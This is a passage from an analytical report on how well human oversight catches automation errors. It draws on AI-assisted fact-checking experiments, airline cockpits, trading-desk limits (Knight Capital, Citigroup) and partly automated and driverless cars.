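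Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Dell'Acqua gave different numbers for the two imperfect systems, but he also described them in slightly different words. For example, he said one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters. Collins is more confident about the results for time and effort.

### A larger test of effort

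In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) provide stronger evidence on effort. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true, and showed them the probability OpenAI's GPT-4o gave for each statement. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when it gave a 50% probability. The checking rule predicts this if people treat the AI's confidence as a guide to its error rate.

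In a second stage, about 2,000 other people judged statements both with and without the AI's assessments. When people saw the assessments, their average time per statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and they used outside sources for 63% of statements rather than 69%. But accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information improved accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore found no benefit in hiding or blurring the AI's assessments to keep people alert, whereas work by Athey and colleagues and by Dell'Acqua suggests there can be one.

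Participants' overconfidence in their own judgment was also a larger source of error than lost effort. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to follow it, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to that overconfidence. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people only the statements it was uncertain about. This arrangement reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

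These participants were members of the public judging low-stakes statements, and they learned the right answer after each one, which many reviewers at work never do. The experiment also counted every error equally, whereas oversight mandates are meant mainly to prevent the most harmful ones.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how accurate decisions would be using a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, if people responded to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending people only its uncertain cases, about 14% of the total, would raise accuracy to 86.7%. Having a person decide every case with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%.

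## Airline cockpits and trading desks

If human oversight works anywhere, it should work in airline cockpits and on trading desks. Pilots and traders have to qualify before they start, regulators inspect their employers, and serious errors soon become obvious. Both industries have decades of experience with automation. Airline rules require two pilots to supervise it, while American securities rules require automatic limits because people react too slowly.

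### What supports an airline pilot

On most flights, the autopilot steers for most of the journey and an autothrottle sets the engine power. One pilot manages the flight path while the other monitors the instruments, checks that the automation is doing what the crew intended, and speaks up if it isn't.

Pilots get more help with overseeing automation than most reviewers of AI systems do. Airlines test them in simulators, typically every six months, on failures that few will ever meet in the air, which gives them practice that ordinary monitoring does not. NASA has also collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. These reports let the industry learn from errors that caused no harm.

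Flying has become far safer with pilots overseeing automation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. Oversight can't explain all of this improvement, because engines also became more reliable, manufacturers added warnings of nearby terrain and aircraft, and air traffic control improved. Automation also took over tasks that tired pilots do badly. Every airline kept its pilots, so nobody can compare this record with that of similar flights without them.

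Simulator evidence on pilots' skills is mixed. In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those are the skills a supervisor needs most, and a test of hand-flying alone would not show that they had been lost.

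### Two failures of monitoring

Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a 26-year-old Boeing 737, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta in January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, blamed a faulty autothrottle and pilots who had not monitored it properly, according to Reuters' *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). The autothrottle kept reducing power on the left engine but not the right, and the uneven thrust rolled the plane to the left.

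According to Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*, KNKT concluded that the pilots had enough time to notice the uneven thrust levers. But once an alarm warned them of the steep bank, they had less than 30 seconds to recover before the flight recorder stopped. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* adds that the pilots apparently believed the plane was turning right, as they had commanded, and that the airline had not trained them adequately to recover from such a roll. An automatic monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle when the thrust became uneven, but it acted too late.

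Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* treats the crash as an example of pilots losing attention while passively monitoring a reliable system. Misplaced trust seems a better explanation, because the flight lasted only about four minutes and the maintenance logs recorded 65 autothrottle problems since 2013.

The airline had also left the fault unresolved. The South China Morning Post notes that a plane may fly without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the levers by hand. This is reasonable if the crew switches the system off. An autothrottle that usually works is more dangerous than one that is off, because the crew has to notice the moment it stops working. The pilots' ability to step in may have made the repair seem less urgent.

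Boeing relied on pilots in a similar way when it designed the 737 MAX. It added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if the software activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. KNKT found that this assumption helped to justify relying on one sensor. In the terms of the liability models, Boeing spent less on design because it expected the reviewer, here the pilot, to catch failures, and it overestimated how many the pilot would catch.

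False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many simultaneous alarms a failed sensor would set off. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air pilots could not have prepared for the failure, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The Ethiopian crew knew about it from warnings issued after the first crash, and at one point cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but still lost control.

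Boeing's chief executive and some American politicians initially pointed to the pilots' actions. In its report on the Lion Air crash, KNKT spread responsibility across the design, its certification, a badly calibrated sensor, maintenance and the crew. Most of the money paid out came from Boeing, which agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the US regulator. About $1.77 billion of this was for airlines, $500 million was for victims' families and $244 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

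Having pilots in the cockpit did not spare Boeing from paying, but it had already led the company to take weaker precautions. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, limited how far the system could move the nose, and gave pilots more training. The first two changes reduce the need for pilots to respond quickly.

### What the second pilot adds

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe. In the main experiment, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator, a passenger falling ill and the failure of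 two hydraulic systems. The first officer flew alone and could call back the captain, who was then supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes to allow for grogginess.

In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain. Four of those crews changed that decision once the captain was back on duty. Waiting also reduced the options in one run, where the first officer kept flying towards Iceland while closer airports in the British Isles became less accessible. Another first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off a second alarm. Three first officers rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures at 8 or more out of 10.

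These results suggest that a colleague is useful for questioning decisions as well as watching instruments. They don't show how much safer two pilots are, because no crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout. Rutten and colleagues describe the experiment as a qualitative search for hazards, too small to estimate how often they occur.

Two pilots can also make the same mistake. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, decided the nearby runways were too short, and flew on to London, adding about an hour to a flight that was supposed to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews left it out as a deliberate precaution or by mistake. They also warn that hearing the first officer's diagnosis first may bias a returning captain.

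*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) provides evidence on another of the second pilot's jobs, noticing when the first is unfit to fly. In a separate simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague is a useful safeguard but can take time to notice a problem. In a 1971 study cited in the report, pilots took an average of 1.5 minutes, and up to 4 minutes, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly impaired.

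EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than a finding that doing so is dangerous, but it was enough to keep the second pilot. In aviation, anyone who wants to remove a human check has to prove that the replacement is as good. Most AI oversight laws, however, don't require proof that the human check works.

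A second reviewer is easier to justify in aviation because the stakes are so high. In the running example, one careful reviewer of the basic design leaves 8 errors per 1,000 decisions. An equally skilled second reviewer who worked independently would catch 4.8 of them, at a cost of $50,000. If each error costs $10,000, this would prevent $48,000 of harm, slightly less than the cost of the review, but at $20,000 per error it would prevent $96,000. The benefit would be smaller if the second reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the first.

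### Automatic limits on trading

Stockbrokers face a different problem, because an error can multiply before anyone understands it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 to deal with this. A broker that sends orders to an exchange must have automatic controls that check each order before it reaches the market. The controls must reject an order that would exceed a preset financial limit, appears to be a duplicate, or has a price or size that looks wrong.

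The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) uses an example to show why controls must act quickly. A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards their limits, but the SEC insisted on counting orders as they were entered, while letting firms discount those unlikely to be completed. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that brokers need automatic controls, not just manual checks, unless the whole trade is manual.

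Under the rule, people still choose the limits, review the controls at least once a year and investigate problems, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. People are better suited to these tasks than to intercepting orders, because they can spend hours or days on them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, which then handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its order system on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who had not copied new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that activated an old function still present on that server. That function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. The system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes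 while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which was not connected to the order system. The main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the faulty function on those servers too.

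The SEC found that a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation. There was plenty of time for that check, since the installation had started days earlier. But once the orders were flowing, staff had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while losses mounted, with no guidance on when to disconnect the system.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, reviews and procedures, in the first case brought under the rule. It did not penalise the technician who had missed a server. It also found the chief executive's certificate defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight's internal reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not cover what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A certificate based on such a review, much like a reviewer's signature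 on an unread file, is weak evidence that anyone had checked for that risk.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In Citigroup's case, a person made the original mistake and then failed to act on the machine's warnings. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The trader checked the total, but a missing price feed made the screen multiply the number of units by minus one and display −58,000,000, which looked right.

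The order then passed through a series of checks, some automatic and some human.

| Check | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on individual shares | Software | Blocked $248bn |
| List of 711 warnings | Trader | Overrode every warning that could be overridden |
| Final confirmation showing about $196bn | Trader | Clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Software | Blocked $7bn |
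| Controls during trading | Software | Suspended $163bn |
| Live monitoring | Two teams | Did not alert the trader |
| Review of overall risk | Trader | Noticed the error and cancelled the rest |

The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by about 4%. The firm lost $48 million. Software had blocked or suspended most of the order and split the rest into small pieces to sell over the day, which gave the trader time to act.

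The warnings were a poor test of the trader's judgment. Only 18 of the 711 lines were visible at once, and the trader could override the warnings without scrolling through the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of large financial firms, describes them in its *Final Notice* (2024) as easily "clicked through". Still, the final confirmation showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one, and a better-designed warning list would not have guaranteed that the trader read it.

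The monitoring teams did no better. One was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it, who normally watched other trades, did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled and followed up four hours later.

One more automatic limit would have prevented the loss. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked any basket of shares above a fixed total value since 2013, but the firm had never added this block in London. It had also loosened a control on price movements in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and not reviewed it since. For weak systems and controls, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. The FCA (2024) reports that Citigroup did not dispute its findings. Within two weeks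 of the error, Citigroup had added the missing block and tightened the price control.

Warnings that a person can override remain common in trading. In its guidance on the *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, recommends that staff record why they released a flagged order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This makes overriding a warning more work than heeding it, whereas at Citigroup one click was enough to override hundreds of warnings.

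### When a hard limit is safer than a person

A hard limit is most useful when harm builds up faster than people can diagnose it and stopping does little harm. Both conditions usually hold in trading. A rejected order may annoy a customer or miss a good price, and brokers complained to the SEC that controls on duplicates could block genuine orders, but someone can normally correct the mistake and resubmit. An airliner, by contrast, cannot stop in mid-air. MCAS, an automatic safeguard meant to stop the nose from rising too far, caused two crashes by intervening when the nose was not too high.

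Both industries also show how checks that depend on the same information can fail together. At Citigroup, missing price data made the total on the trader's screen misleading and also kept the basket's value from appearing in the warning about its size. A second person looking at the same screen might not have helped much. The trader finally caught the error by looking at a separate system that measured the firm's overall risk.

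Bearing the loss did not make either trading firm careful enough. Pilots risk their own lives in a crash, yet private pilots still became more careful when they lost the right to sue aircraft makers. Knight also had a strong reason to be careful, since its own loss was 38 times the SEC's penalty. It ran its own order system, so it had no outside maker to rely on or blame. But after losing nearly $7.5 million to a different software error in October 2011, it fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could fail in a similar way. Like the overconfident user in the liability models, it seems to have underestimated the risk.

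A legal requirement for specific limits can correct that misjudgment, provided somebody checks that the limits exist and work. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate without such limits in place. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger when they should, which a firm can do by entering an oversized order in a test system. It is much harder to test whether a trader will read the 19th warning on a busy morning.

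## Partly automated cars

Private motorists get far less training and support for supervising automation than pilots or traders do. In a car that steers itself, the car company is the maker, the driver is both user and reviewer, and the victim is often a stranger. Driving is also the closest thing to a direct test of the liability models, because most automated cars now require the driver to watch the road and be responsible for the driving, while in a few the company takes on both.

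### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts cars into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who usually answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | At most, steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver, though the maker may share liability for a defect |
| 3 | All the driving in set conditions | System, but the driver must take over when asked | Varies by country |
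| 4 | All the driving in set conditions, including stopping safely without help | System | Usually the company that runs the service |
| 5 | All the driving everywhere | System | No such car is on sale |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2. The most important step for liability is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road. But the levels only describe how driving tasks are split between the driver and the car, and don't determine who pays for a crash. In Germany, for example, a car's keeper owes victims compensation regardless of fault even when the car drives itself, and the keeper's insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker.

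### Crash rates with supervised systems

If supervised automation prevents crashes, cars with it should crash less often than similar cars without it. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, looked for this effect in BMWs and Nissans. Insurance claims were a poor measure because many come from low-speed bumps, while drivers mostly use these systems on fast roads. So Jessica Cicchino of the institute used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, and counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that the systems might prevent.

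Nissans with the Level 2 system crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have switched it on. Something else about the cars or their buyers therefore probably explains the difference. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on before any given crash, and the newest cars in the study dated from 2019. The study is weak evidence about today's systems, and it does not support the idea that supervised automation made these cars safer.

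Crash-avoidance features have a much better record. Earlier studies found that forward-collision warnings combined with automatic emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that bundles of such features cut insurance claims on Mazdas by up to 39%. With these features, a person drives and the system intervenes when she misses something, whereas with Level 2 the person must watch for the system's rare failures.

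Official crash counts don't show which Level 2 system is safest. US makers must report serious crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use. Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum and of another from NTSB investigators. The makers also don't publish comparable figures for miles driven with the systems on.

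### Where drivers look

Drivers look away more when a Level 2 system is on. Ian Reagan and colleagues followed volunteers who drove a Volvo with such a system for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The NTSB cites other road studies in which drivers took longer glances away from the road with Level 2 than when driving manually.

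Distraction matters most when the driver has time to avoid a crash. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars, published a review of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those it was visible for at least ten. The review covered only crashes, so it can't show how often Autopilot drivers reacted in time.

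The NTSB's 2026 report describes a similar failure. In February 2024, a Ford using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 74 mph in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. A camera tracking the Ford driver's eyes recorded him looking at the road three times in the last five seconds before the crash, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent most of the remaining time looking at the car's central screen. The driver ahead of him had seen the stationary car and changed lanes.

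A second BlueCruise crash killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later. The driver was impaired, driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Ford's camera recorded her as watching the road. When investigators recreated her position in another car, the system made the same mistake every time.

### Whether stricter monitoring prevents crashes

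The systems in both Fords fell well short of the standard that Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, now sets for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | A fraction of a second | 2 seconds |
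| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Missed | Must detect it |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met the European standard should have warned him about his repeated glances. But Ford's system had already warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to looking at the screen, so another warning might not have been enough.

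Most systems on the American market had weak safeguards when IIHS first rated them in 2024. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11, including BlueCruise, poor. These ratings measure features such as how quickly a system warns an inattentive driver, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

There is little direct evidence on crashes. Tesla strengthened Autopilot's warnings on about two million cars in a recall that began in December 2023. By the following April, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars and had opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Without the number of miles driven before and after the update, those 20 crashes can't show whether the crash rate fell.

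There is better evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS recorded 14 people driving Teslas for a month, during which Autopilot gave 3,858 attention warnings. Warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64% after the first week. But many drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time and return to what they were doing. Other IIHS research, reported in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, found that drivers stay more engaged if they can make small steering corrections without switching the system off. This suggests that these systems should give drivers something to do as well as warn them.

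A monitor also can't make up for a system that doesn't recognise its own limits. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. The cars either failed to detect that their cameras could not see properly or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It was still open in August, when NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer one of its questions.

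Better braking would protect people even when the driver never looks up. From September 2029, most new American cars must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and must start braking for one at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car doing 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The braking systems on the two Fords didn't brake at all, and Ford hadn't expected them to detect a stationary car at night at such speeds.

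### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself but employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to supervise it. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

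The same report blamed Uber's design. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by one second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

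Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber relied on the operator instead, as Zarra notes in *The cost of AI-driven accidents*. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

Yet Uber had weakened that safeguard too. A few months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, so it was unlikely to discover that someone regularly used a phone. The NTSB listed this poor supervision among the contributing causes, along with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and failure to guard against complacency. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

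Uber settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. When Uber resumed testing, it restored the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking, so both precautions had been available all along.

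### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

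In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), Tesla's supporters reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused false stops.

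The objection about false stops is reasonable. The argument about industry custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a system with a driver-facing camera and road restrictions since 2017. That same year, the NTSB urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to keep their systems off unsuitable roads and to find a better way to check that drivers were engaged. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had less reason to think he could look down.

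Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

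The strength of the verdict's incentive depends largely on the punitive damages. If Tesla owed only a fixed one-third of the harm, it would have too little reason to spend on safety. With punitive damages, it owes nearly twice the victims' losses, which the jury valued at $129 million. If victims won awards this large in just over half of such crashes, Tesla would bear the full cost of the crashes on average.

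Nobody outside Tesla can calculate what it expects to pay, because it usually settles. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). It settled another, over a 2023 crash in California, on confidential terms shortly before trial (凤凰网, 2026, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*). The judge in the California case had allowed claims that Tesla's marketing misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. In the liability models, a maker that leads users to overestimate its system makes them less careful and reduces its own incentive to improve the system.

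Drivers can still defeat the safeguards. Oversight laws require that people be able to overrule a machine, but this power can cause harm as well as prevent it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

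### When the maker accepts responsibility

Carmakers have been far more cautious with cars that let the driver look away. Mercedes began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and said it would accept responsibility for the driving when customers used the system properly. At first it worked only on motorways, in good conditions and at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). By comparison, Ford lets drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, and use the version that requires a hand on the wheel at up to 113 mph.

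Drive Pilot gives the driver about ten seconds to take over and stops the car if she doesn't. This caution came partly from UN rules, which required the ten seconds and originally set the same 60 km/h limit. But the rules have allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023, and Mercedes raised its own limit only to 95 km/h, in 2025. Mercedes may have stopped there because of its liability, the limits of its sensors, or both.

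Few people have been able to buy such a system. Audi developed one for its A8 in 2017 but abandoned it in 2020 amid legal uncertainty, without switching it on for customers. Honda leased only 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in January 2026, citing weak demand and high costs. Ford still plans an eyes-free system for 2028, according to ArcaMax. Low demand is partly a result of the makers' caution, because a buyer gains little from a system that works mostly in traffic jams.

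The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will test the same arrangement on a larger scale. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the driving seat who isn't driving. While an authorised system is driving, this person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as for speeding or dangerous driving. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator and can face fines or lose its authorisation. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it.

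The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and must respond if the car signals that she should take over. She is responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover runs out, and she remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The Act therefore relies on people to respond to a clear request, but not to watch for failures. Under an earlier act of 2018, the car's insurer pays victims first and can recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. The government plans to bring the newer Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no crash data under it yet.

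### Driverless services

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat and has published the most detailed safety record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, show 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

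An earlier analysis with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend less on what a company chooses to report. Waymo had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have about 26 over the same distance. Waymo took part in both studies, but minor choices of method can't explain differences this large.

The comparison with human drivers still has weaknesses. In the period Kusano studied, Waymo carried passengers mainly on city streets, so the results are weak evidence about safety on motorways. Companies must report even minor contacts by driverless cars, while people often don't report small collisions, which makes Waymo look worse unless researchers adjust for the difference. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence over the distance studied, since about 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US.

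Other driverless services have shorter or worse records. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in 2024. Tesla began a service in Austin in 2025 with employees on board. It has withheld the descriptions of its crashes from the public federal database, so outsiders can't tell how many were its fault. The weakest services tend to close, so an average across those still running will make driverless cars look safer than they have been overall.

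### The record against the models

The evidence fits well with the prediction that people pay less attention as systems take over more of the work. Level 2 drivers look away even though they risk their own lives and a lawsuit. Like the "naive" users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, many seem not to foresee their own inattention, and a larger penalty can't make them guard against a risk they don't perceive.

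Uber's conduct also fits the prediction that a maker may spend less on design when it expects someone else to catch the errors. But this is only one case, and Uber owned the car and employed the operator, so it couldn't have expected to escape liability altogether. It also appears to have overestimated the operator it relied on.

Makers that accept responsibility have imposed narrower conditions and sold fewer cars, as the models of strict liability predict. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, predicts that strict liability for both drivers and makers increases the adoption of fully autonomous cars, because buying one frees the driver from liability. Buyers of Level 3 cars get much less of that benefit, since they still have to drive most of the time. The model also predicts that owners freed from liability will drive too much. No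 country has enough privately owned driverless cars to test this.

None of this isolates the effect of liability. A company is more likely to accept responsibility if its system is already good, so Waymo's record may reflect better technology rather than stronger incentives. Waymo also maintains its own cars, chooses which cities they drive in and has staff who can advise a car remotely, whereas a Level 2 system has to work with whoever bought the car, even if they are drunk. Level 3 cars mostly drive in slow motorway traffic, where serious crashes are rare anyway.

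A cleaner test would compare the same car on the same roads before and after responsibility moved from the driver to the maker. Britain could provide something close to this if a maker first sells a system there as a driver aid and later gets it authorised. But the maker would probably improve the system to win authorisation, and insurers would have to separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of no longer having a driver keep watch.

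## Medical diagnosis and insurance review

Researchers can test a doctor, an AI, and the two together on the same medical cases, which is much harder to do with drivers on public roads. If doctors do better with AI than without it, a hospital has a reason to buy the AI. But the doctor's review improves on the AI's decisions only if the two together do better than the AI alone.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

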